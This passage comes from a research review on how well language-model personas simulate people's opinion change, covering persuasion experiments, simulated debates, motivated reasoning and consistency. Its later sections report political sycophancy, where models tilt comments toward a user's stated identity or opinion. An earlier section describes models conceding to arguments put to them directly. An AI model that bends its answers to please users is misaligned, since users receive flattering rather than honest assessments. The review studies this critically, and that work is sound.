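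In 39% of combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it received any arguments. Every model that completed the full test had some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its position. A few moved in the opposite direction from the arguments. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's support for banning TikTok rose by 12.2% after it received arguments against a ban.

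A model can therefore be rigid or move in the wrong direction without any persona. To find out what the persona contributes, researchers could repeat this experiment with and without party labels. If a model responded to opposing arguments only when it had no label, that would be much stronger evidence of label-following than a shift after a balanced briefing.

Wali and Tayyab ran their experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, and there seems to be no published replication on models from late 2026. Newer models that reason before answering may behave differently.

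### Looking inside the model

Answers alone can't show how a model produced them. Wali and Tayyab accept that their results could come from either a distinct process of retrieving stereotypes or ordinary associations learned in training. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, could help distinguish between the two.

The closest evidence concerns preferences between tasks, not political opinions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical predictor, called a linear probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it would favour a task. The probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma 3 27B had no persona, but the order reversed when the researchers gave the model an evil persona.

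Strengthening or weakening the pattern of activity that the probe had found also changed the model's choices. This worked with several personas, although the probe had been trained without one. A persona prompt can therefore change how a model internally evaluates its options, not just the style of its answers.

Gilg and colleagues did not test how personas respond to new information, so their work doesn't favour either side of the debate about partisan personas. A model could evaluate new arguments from the persona's point of view, or the persona could change the evaluation so much that the arguments no longer matter.

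Activation patching, which Wali and Tayyab suggest for future work, could address this more directly. Researchers would give the same persona two opposing briefings in separate runs, then copy the model's internal activity for one briefing into the other run. If the answer changed to match the copied briefing, the model would be using the briefing's content. If the answer changed when they copied the activity for the party label but not when they copied the activity for the briefing, that would suggest the model was following the label.

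## Does a persona change its mind as its human counterpart did?

A persona usually does not change its mind as its human counterpart did. Personas that start from their counterparts' real opinions may end up with about the right average opinion, but the errors for individuals are large. In most comparisons, personas also change their answers more readily than their counterparts did, and they are persuaded by different arguments.

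### Errors that averages hide

In a paired design, researchers build each persona from one participant, show it the messages that participant saw, and compare its final answer with the participant's. Wali and Tayyab also matched personas to participants, but their main results were average shifts for whole groups, which can be accurate even if individual personas didn't change their minds as their counterparts did.

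Suppose two people read some comments and then rate a proposal from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| | Person | Persona | Difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second pair | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The mean difference is 0, which looks perfect, but both personas took the wrong side. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the direction of each error, so the errors can't cancel. For *n* pairs, with *h*ᵢ for the person's answer and *m*ᵢ for the persona's,

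mean difference = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / *n*

MAE = Σ|*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| / *n*.

Comparing the two distributions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each contains one 1 and one −1.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 studies of personas paired with real people, converts this error into an accuracy score by dividing it by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. The two pairs above score 0.5. The paper also reports the correlation between people's answers and their personas', because accuracy can be misleading when most people agree. If 90% of people answer 1 and the rest answer 2, a simulation that always answers 1 has an accuracy of 0.975, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

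### Three comments from Reddit

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues used a paired design in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 British participants about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 to 2, read three comments from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and rated it again. The comments were mostly in favour, mostly against, or fairly neutral.

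Each persona listed the participant's demographics, scores on the Big Five personality traits, familiarity with the topic and initial rating. The model then read the same comments and predicted the second rating. These are the results for the six main models:

| | Mean difference (person minus persona) | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
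| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in one direction after correction for multiple tests, and that bias was small on a scale four points long. Individual errors were much larger than the average bias. GPT-5 mini had the second-largest mean absolute error, but its errors cancelled out, so its mean difference was the smallest and close to zero.

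Some errors also cancelled out across versions of the same question. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income". People's support for basic income fell by 0.43 points with the positive statement and 0.36 with the negative one. Support among Gemini's personas fell by 0.54 points with the positive statement but only 0.05 with the negative one.

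These results all depended on giving the model the participant's initial rating. When Pohl and colleagues withheld it and asked the models to generate it from the rest of the persona, all six produced the wrong distribution, with too few strong opinions. The models' second ratings, which built on these first ones, were also significantly biased. This is a particular problem for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from opinions the model produced in the previous one.

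The demographic and personality details seemed to add little. Removing them from three models' personas had no consistent effect on the mean difference, although that measure could miss larger errors for individuals. Among the participants, these details hardly predicted who would change their mind. The main exception was a difference between part-time and full-time workers.

The models' personas also changed their ratings more often than people, who often kept their initial rating, and tended to move in smaller steps. One possible reason, which Pohl and colleagues did not test, is that instruction-tuned models tend to take an action when a prompt mentions it, so asking for an updated opinion may itself encourage an update.

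Participants and models also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were. Pohl and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, about what random rankings would give. People disagreed about which comments were most convincing, while each model tended to rank the same comments highest whatever persona it had. A persona could therefore give the same final answer as the person while ranking different comments as most convincing.

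### Why these personas were too neutral

Most of the models gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones, even when given the real initial ratings. The topics and personas were very different from those behind the earlier evidence that simulated partisans are too extreme, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Pohl and colleagues chose topics on which people might change their minds, avoiding those closely tied to identity. The topics ranged from political issues such as basic income to non-political ones such as penalty shootouts. The personas had no party or ideology. By contrast, the American studies that found exaggerated gaps mostly asked about partisan issues and told the model which party the person supported.

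Models' tendency to give the typical answer for a description could produce both results. "Strong Republican" will lead a model to a conservative answer on gun control, but a 45-year-old's level of agreeableness barely helps it guess their view of penalty shootouts, so a neutral answer is a safe guess. The European personas that Suchecki and Florès tested also lacked party labels, but they listed 21 personal values, so the models had much more to exaggerate.

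This explanation would be easy to test by adding each participant's party to the personas and asking about both kinds of topic. If it is right, the party label should push answers towards the extremes on partisan issues and make little difference to answers about shootouts.

### When most people barely move

Simulations are hard to judge because people are reluctant to change their minds. Personas that always repeated their counterparts' initial answers would be exactly right about everyone who kept the same opinion.

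The average change in opinion can also be unlike almost any individual's. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their agreement with a claim after each message from GPT-5 as it tried to persuade them. The participants fell into two groups. On a normalised scale, 44 people moved towards GPT-5's position by an average of 0.04, while the other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, before drifting partly back. The overall average is about 0.23. A simulation in which everyone moved by that amount would match the average but resemble neither group.

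Moore and colleagues also had language models play the people being persuaded. GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and changes of opinion looked, giving real people an average of 80 out of 100 and an ordinary prompted model 65. These scores are only suggestive, because the judge was a language model.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, propose a check that researchers can make before running any simulation. Researchers often count a simulated effect as a match if it is reliably within some margin of the human effect. A simulation that ignores the message completely, and so has an effect of exactly 0, will also pass if

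|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

They applied this to an experiment with 4,003 Americans, in which some learned that 79% of the public thinks Americans should try to fight global warming. The message changed people's willingness to speak out about the climate by only 0.007 standard deviations (standard error 0.028). The left side of the formula is therefore 0.053, well below the margin of 0.10, so a simulation in which nobody responded to the message would have passed.

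Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed this test, using personas built from the respondents' own earlier answers. So did two smaller models whose effects were slightly negative. But the message had a much larger effect on people's estimates of others' support for climate action, and the simulation reproduced that effect poorly. People's estimates rose by 0.351 standard deviations, while those of Sonnet's personas rose by 0.065, less than a fifth as much.

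The more people had underestimated support, the more they raised their estimates, and this relationship was almost as strong among Sonnet's personas (−0.162, compared with −0.182 for people). A simulation can therefore get the differences between people roughly right and still badly understate the average change.

Shao and colleagues also reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 matched the human result for 58 of 156 effects, but a prediction of no effect would also have matched 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 can predict how people respond, because a model with equally noisy predictions and no such ability would match fewer than two such effects on average.

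### Learning what others think

Other people's opinions are a different kind of information. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) built personas for 341 people who took part in an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. The participants rated how true a statement was from 0 to 4, saw what several others thought of it, and could then change their rating. The researchers repeated the procedure with twelve open models, showing each persona the opinions its counterpart had seen.

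To measure social influence, Proma and colleagues calculated the correlation between two quantities:

- the others' average rating minus the person's initial rating
- the person's new rating minus their initial rating.

A high correlation means that people reliably move towards those around them. The correlation was about 0.32 for the participants. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and highest for Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.55. For the remaining model, Qwen3 4B, it was close to zero. The models' ratings also changed more than the participants' on average, which supports the conclusion that the models conform more than people do.

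However, several features of the experiment may exaggerate the difference. The initial rating appears in both quantities, so randomness in it can create a correlation even if the other answers had no influence. If a persona's first answer happens to be unusually low, the others will seem high by comparison, and a more typical second answer will look like a move towards them. People's answers are partly random too, but the models ran at a temperature of 1.2, which adds randomness. The models saw their first answer before giving the second, which should limit this effect. The prompt also asked for a short rationale "explaining your update", which suggests that the rating ought to change.

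The personas also started from ratings that the models had generated, which matched people's real initial ratings poorly (the best correlation was 0.31). Models that reason before answering disagreed with the statements much more than people did, perhaps because two-thirds of the statements were false and the models recognised them as false. If so, a persona's change of opinion is not directly comparable to that of a person who started without that information.

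### Playing the writer or predicting the writer

The wording of the task can reverse the result. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) also used ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters give a delta symbol to replies that change their view. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had earned a delta.

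Eight models judged each reply separately in two ways. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether its view had changed. In the third-person version, it predicted, as an outside observer, whether the poster's view had changed. The models received the original post but nothing else about its writer, so the persona was much less detailed than in the other studies.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so κ here equals 1 minus twice the error rate. In the first-person version, κ ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Even GPT-5.5 was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

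Moving to the third person made every model more resistant to persuasion. The change was most dramatic for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Share of all judgements | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a reply that had not changed the poster's view | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Rejected a reply that had | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| All errors | 45.6% | 46.8% |

The error rate hardly changed, but the errors reversed direction. These figures imply that Gemini was persuaded by about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but expected only about 20% to persuade the poster when it was an observer. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model is more inclined to give in when it faces an argument directly, which resembles sycophancy. Proma and colleagues also wrote their prompts in the second person ("You are the person"), putting the model in the same position as Chen and colleagues' poster, which may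 have contributed to the conformity they found.

The models also differed from people in which replies persuaded them. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new vocabulary, a sign of new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24%, but only 1% of the replies were purely emotional.

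The human labels are imperfect because a poster might be persuaded without awarding a delta, or might award one only after further discussion, which the dataset would count as a failure. These errors limit how well any model could do, but they can't explain why the same model gave such different answers in the first and third person.

### Do personas reason towards the answer they want?

Motivated reasoning means interpreting information in a way that leads to a desired conclusion. A Republican might accept weak evidence for a Republican policy but look for flaws in equally weak evidence against it.

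Two studies seem to disagree about whether language models show human-like motivated reasoning. In *Persona-assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) concluded that models assigned personas do. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) found that models did not reproduce the human pattern.

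Pate and colleagues used ten models, without personas, to repeat four political experiments published between 2013 and 2016. In one of them, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked people about an energy law and varied which parties supported it. Participants who were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their own party. In another, people followed their party's position on oil drilling and immigration only when they learned that the parties were polarised on the issue.

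Pate and colleagues checked whether the experimental conditions that raised or lowered people's support did the same for the models. The highest correlation was a moderate 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study. But the same model's correlation was −0.26 in the study of drilling and immigration, so it did not consistently match the human pattern. Many models refused to answer so often that Pate and colleagues had to leave them out of some comparisons, and only three gave enough answers in all four studies.

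A model without a persona is an odd subject for these experiments because it has no party affiliation. Where the human results were divided by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, since most models lean left. But asking a model to justify an affiliation it doesn't have may not motivate it at all.

They therefore also tried personas in one study, listing party, ideology, demographics and interest in politics. This is how the tests compare:

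| | Dash and colleagues | Pate and colleagues, main test | Pate and colleagues, persona test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Traits such as political affiliation and gender | None | Party, ideology and demographics |
| Question | Does the persona affect how the model evaluates information? | Do cues about goals and parties change opinions as they do in people? | Do claims and warnings about science change opinions as they do in people? |
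| Result | Human-like motivated reasoning | No consistent match | No match |

The first two results are compatible. A model could judge evidence differently as a Democrat than as a Republican, and still not respond like a person when reminded of its party or asked to be even-handed. Antelmi and colleagues found that partisan personas disagreed most about messages that used persuasion techniques. This is also evidence that a partisan label can affect how a model judges a message, but it doesn't show that the label affects the model's judgment as it would a person's.

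The persona test is more direct evidence against the idea that personas reason like people, but it is weak evidence. The study tried to bias people's reasoning about fracking and carbon nanotubes by politicising the science, not by telling them what their party thought. Without personas, the models supported both technologies in almost every condition, which left little room for messages to increase that support. Adding personas changed the answers, but the correlations with the human results were still below 0.24 and not significant. Pate and colleagues did not give personas to the models in the three studies with party endorsements, where a party label should matter most. The demographic information needed to create personas was unpublished for two of those studies.

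## Do simulated citizens influence one another in debate?

Simulated citizens influence one another much less than their debates suggest. They answer each other's points and often change sides. But in the most carefully controlled experiment so far, most models' groups ended with almost the same balance of opinion, on average, when none of the agents could see what the others had written. (Researchers usually call the personas in a debate agents.)

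### Drift towards the model's own position

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a "Default" agent whose whole persona was "You are an American". Results were similar with GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B. The model first wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, the agents rated the seriousness of the problem under debate from 0 to 10, and these ratings were not part of the conversation.

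The Default agent hardly changed its views, while the partisans moved towards them. Its views were closer to the Democrat's on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republican usually moved further. The partisans drifted in the same direction when the Default agent was absent, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate as they talked. Real people may do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised.

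To test whether the model's own leaning was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral further on 2,000 answers from a Republican persona and repeated the debates with the same life stories. The agents' ratings then shifted in a Republican direction.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in ten-round debates. The study mainly used Llama 3.2, but also tested GPT-4o mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. A judge model, Mistral 7B, scored each statement from 1 to 7. Republican agents generally moved towards Democratic positions, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly kept their positions. Exceptions included a Llama Republican that became more opposed to gun control. Pairs of agents from the same party rarely became more extreme on their own, but on some topics they did once a neutral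 agent joined them.

All these debates had at least two participants, so they can't show whether the agents persuaded each other or would have changed their opinions anyway. Agents may also start with a leaning that their stated opinion doesn't reveal, as *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found in some model families.

### What the personas thought before debating

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, and also checked whether their agents resembled the public in the first place. This is a different study from Jang, Kim and Lee's on GPT-4o's repeated answers.

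They used 640 Korean personas, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona also had an occupation, a household and a short life story, but no party. The personas answered eight questions based on two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, with its reasoning switched off. These are the percentages who preferred the first of two policies:

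| Choice | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection over economic growth | 68 | 90 |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 |
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 70 | 97 |
| Renewable energy over recycling technology | 51 | 12 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 |
| More childcare support over a better curriculum | 58 | 79 |
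| Tax benefits over cash support | 56 | 11 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved housing for families | 53 | 98 |

The average error across demographic groups was 29 percentage points. The personas also failed to show which groups favoured a policy more. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the real direction 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times.

Some of these reversals occur because the personas answered almost unanimously, leaving differences between groups so small that they can easily point either way. But the personas did no better on the one question that clearly divided them, penalties versus voluntary efforts, matching only 10 of 22 comparisons. Personas aged 60 and over were the least supportive of penalties, at 32%. Among real people, that age group was more supportive (53%) than those under 30 (49%).

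Personas with basic demographics reduced the average error per question from 41 points to 30, but the full life story did not reduce it further (31 points). The other five models were 23 to 31 points off, and none matched the direction of group differences in a majority of comparisons. A smaller test with American personas gave an average error of 33 points.

Real respondents had ranked longer lists of options, which the researchers reduced to two positions. This simplification does not seem to explain the error, because giving GPT-6-sol the original questionnaire did not reduce it. The personas' answers to that questionnaire were also much more alike than real people's. On three questions with eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real respondents matched in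 the same way.

### Debating alone

Each debate had six agents, three on each side according to their own survey answers. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and added two to four sentences. The agents also chose a side before the debate and after each round, but these choices never appeared in the discussion.

Jang and colleagues compared this with two controls:

- In a **sealed monologue**, the same agents wrote the same number of statements, but each saw only its own earlier ones.
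- In a **re-ask**, the agents answered the survey again without writing or reading anything.

Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides during the debates. On most questions, the initial three-against-three split became a clear majority. The table shows the average number of GPT-6-sol's six agents that favoured the first option at the end. It leaves out parental leave because so few personas preferred higher pay that balanced groups could not be formed.

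| Choice | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection over growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewables over recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare support over curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Housing loans over reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

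The agents moved in the same direction and about as far in monologue, where they heard from no one else, as they did in debate. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was reliably less than half an agent. The exception was Qwen-3.8-flash, whose debates ended with between 0.16 and 0.68 more agents on the first side than its monologues did.

Random changes between one survey and the next can't explain the new majorities. When asked the same questions again, GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers and the other models changed between 5% and 30%, but the groups stayed close to an even split. The agents apparently had to write something before opinion shifted consistently in one direction.

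The starting opinions mattered little. On six of the seven questions, groups that began unanimous on either side ended close to those that began evenly divided. In an extreme case, all six GPT-6-luna agents began by preferring a better curriculum and ended by preferring more childcare support, so no initial minority could have won over the majority.

This resembles the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, but a single built-in opinion can't fully explain it. Given only the persona "You are a South Korean citizen", GPT-6-sol chose climate adaptation 19% of the time and renewables 100% of the time. On both questions, its debates ended on the opposite side, which most of the detailed personas had chosen. The model therefore seems to have drawn the agents towards its typical answer for this set of personas.

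### What peers did change

Similar averages can hide differences between individual groups, just as they can between people and their personas. But the outcome of a monologue also varies by chance, so Jang and colleagues ran each monologue twice and calculated

peer effect = |debate − monologue| − |monologue − repeated monologue|,

where each term is the number of agents on the first side at the end. The average for GPT-6-sol was 0.32 agents per group, and it was between 0.18 and 0.59 across the six models. It was reliably above zero in five of them.

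Peers therefore had some influence, though it was small for a group of six. For GPT-6-sol, it was largest on the question of penalties versus voluntary efforts, at 1.2 agents. One plausible reason is that the model had no strong typical answer to that question, so the other agents' arguments could have more effect.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) found that agents ended with less varied opinions when they interacted in groups than when the same agents were alone in 98 of 108 runs. Even alone, though, the agents' opinions lost 44% of their variance on average.

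### Reminding agents of their position

As in Wali and Tayyab's experiment, none of the prompts included the agents' first survey answers, so some apparent changes of mind could be new answers given without a record of the old ones.

In another version of the debate, Jang and colleagues added one line to the prompt for each agent's first statement, saying which side it supported. They then surveyed the agents in two ways, first with the full discussion and then without the agent's own statements. The table gives the percentage that changed sides:

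| Model | No reminder | Reminder | Reminder, own statements hidden from survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6-luna | 49 | 15 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40 | 1 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 46 | 11 | 43 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44 | 5 | 32 |

The reminder made most agents keep their side, even though it appeared only once and not in the survey. It seems to have worked mainly through the agents' own statements. After the reminder, an agent argued for its side, and the later survey included that argument. Hiding the agent's own statements brought back much of the movement, though less for GPT-6-sol. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, hiding a like-minded peer's statements instead had no effect.

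The model may have stayed consistent with its earlier text, or it may have treated the reminder as an instruction to keep defending that side. The experiment can't show which. Either way, researchers could make the same agents look open-minded or rigid by adding or removing a single line.

### Comparison with a real deliberation

Jang and colleagues had no human debate to compare with these results, so they also simulated one that had taken place. In 2017, South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, suspended work on two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of citizens whether to finish them. The event was a deliberative poll, like America in One Room.

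According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, the 471 participants received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures and could put questions to experts. They then met for three days and held discussions in moderated groups of nine or ten. The panel recommended finishing the reactors, as Jung (2017) reported in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, and Moon accepted the result.

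For each model, the researchers created 498 agents from real records of the first survey, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each persona gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

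| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

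At the first stage, only Claude's result was statistically compatible with the panel's. The models ranked groups better than they had on the earlier questions. Where real groups differed by more than five points, each model identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. Party labels may have helped, since some comparisons were between supporters of different parties. Still, the average error within groups was between 10 and 32 points.

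After the information stage, support for resuming rose slightly in the real panel but fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. GPT-6-luna and Qwen were then close to the panel's figure only because they had started too high and fallen towards it. The summaries given to the agents were much shorter than the panel's sourcebook and lectures, which could explain some of the difference in response.

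The panel's figure barely changed during the three-day meeting. In the simulated debates, the corresponding figure moved by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. The monologues gave similar results, within nine points of the debates.

A simulation in which nobody changed their mind could have matched this result, as with the climate message in the previous section. The poll is therefore more useful for detecting simulated opinion changes that didn't occur in real people than for testing whether a model can reproduce real persuasion.

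Many participants also changed position even though the overall figure was stable. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) reports that 24.6% of participants were undecided before the meeting and only 3.3% afterwards. Of the 109 undecided participants it describes, 64 chose to resume construction and 36 to halt it. This split was similar to the one among participants who had already decided, so the overall balance stayed the same.

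The models also did not reliably reproduce how many people reserved judgement at the start. When Jang and colleagues gave agents that option, between 11% and 67% took it in the first survey, compared with 36% of the panel. After the debate, 0–27% of agents reserved judgement, compared with 3.3% of the panel.

Telling agents the real respondent's first answer brought the final figures closer to the panel's, at 43–54%, but mostly because the agents adopted the side given in the prompt. When that side differed from an agent's own answer after the summaries, 88–100% of agents ended on the prompted side.

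All six models had knowledge of which side had won, so some might have done well by recalling the outcome. When the plant was given a fictional name, no model's final result came more than two points closer to the panel's, and three models' results moved further away. Initial support for resuming also fell in five of the six models, so knowledge of the real case may have made those simulations look more accurate.

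### Who made the argument

Jang and colleagues then showed each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its position, keeping the words the same but changing the label on the source. The table shows how many agents switched to the argument's side:

| Source given | GPT-6-sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own previous turn | 92.6% | 80.7–92.6% |
| None | 74.5% | 36.1–91.0% |
| An expert | 33.5% | 14.7–76.3% |
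| Another participant | 18.1% | 9.8–57.0% |

An argument persuaded far fewer agents when it came from another participant than when it had no source. Jang and colleagues conclude that agents discount what their peers say.

However, an argument without a source may look like the agent's own opinion. Even naming an expert as the source reduced switching in every model, which would be strange if the agents were judging how trustworthy the source was. They may instead have been using the text to work out which side they were supposed to be on, and a statement by someone else would tell them less about that. The test has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would discount their peers less.

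### Why good discussion is not evidence of persuasion

The debates appeared to be of high quality. Jang and colleagues scored them with parts of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate how well speakers justify their views, appeal to the common good and respect others. They added a score for reciprocity, which measures whether a statement responds to a specific earlier point. Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-pro judged 630 statements from GPT-6-sol's debates. Reciprocity rose from 0.70 out of 1 in the first round to 0.94 in the third, though justification fell slightly.

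These scores describe what an agent wrote, not why it chose a side. An agent can acknowledge an opponent's argument, give a thoughtful reply and keep exactly the same opinion. The researchers confirmed this by comparing ordinary debates with debates where a reminder or an opening argument had stopped anyone from changing sides:

| | Ordinary debates | Debates with fixed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who changed sides | 47% | 0% |
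| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Appeal to the common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents who gave reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

The debates in which nobody changed sides were more respectful and responsive than the others. The sealed monologues scored at least as high as the debates on justification, common good and respect, although their agents had nobody to talk to.

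The scores are rough. When two of the researchers rated 105 of the statements by hand, they agreed reasonably well about respect (a weighted κ of 0.64) but poorly about the other three qualities (0.19–0.28). Models may also overrate their own writing. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the other two judges gave them 1.95 on average.

Jang and colleagues still see simulated debates as a way to help people find arguments and perspectives they might otherwise miss. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first statement and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. A list of arguments can be useful even if the simulation does not accurately reflect how many people accept each one.

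They have not tested this use, because their human data contain opinions but not the arguments behind them. A test could use agents that had not read a summary of each side's case, and compare their arguments with those real groups raised about the same policy. It should also include sealed monologues, since debate would be unnecessary if agents working alone produced an equally useful list of arguments.

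## Do personas bend to whoever is asking, and do they stay consistent?

Giving a model a persona did little to stop it from adjusting its answers to the user in the one experiment that tested this with political personas. Models describe their personas consistently when researchers ask them to, but they often drift out of character in free conversation. Even perfect consistency is weak evidence of realism, because a persona that only repeats a stereotype is also consistent.

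### Three sources of pressure

Unlike the self-sycophancy discussed earlier, ordinary sycophancy is directed at the user, whose views the model may know or only guess. Three parts of a prompt can push a political answer in some direction:

- the **assigned persona** ("You are a conservative")
- the **user's identity** ("I am a conservative")
- the **user's opinion** ("I think the minimum wage is too high").

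*Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, uses the first two wordings to separate role-play from sycophancy. In a simulation, the persona should affect the answer, but the user should affect it only as much as an interviewer would affect a real respondent.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that some researchers call a model's adaptation to political context steerability rather than sycophancy. They want to know how well someone can deliberately move a model to a given viewpoint, so they may count a change in its answer as a success where others would call it sycophancy.

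### The user's opinion and the user's identity

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the two user cues independently. They wrote 450 political dilemmas with the help of GPT-4.1, each with a short, neutral event that gave evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, and low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise by 20%, but 12% of small businesses move to neighbouring areas.

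Thirteen models wrote a short comment on each event. They received the event alone, or with a description of the user, an opinion from the user, or both. The descriptions covered nine groups from Pew's 2021 classification of American voters, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three judge models scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). The shift was a comment's score minus the score of the comment written from the event alone.

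All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The table shows the difference between each model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning cues, so a larger number means the model bent more:

| | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative score means it moved away from the user's stated opinion. It may have treated the opinion as a claim to rebut, since the task was to comment on an article.

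Across the 13 models, those that bent most to identity tended to bend least to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Thirteen models are too few to establish a general trade-off, but a test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's sycophancy.

However, the identity cue was detailed. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives mentions their support for Donald Trump and their views on abortion, same-sex marriage and military strength. The prompt also said that the model was writing for this user, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the comment. A passing "I'm a conservative" might have less effect.

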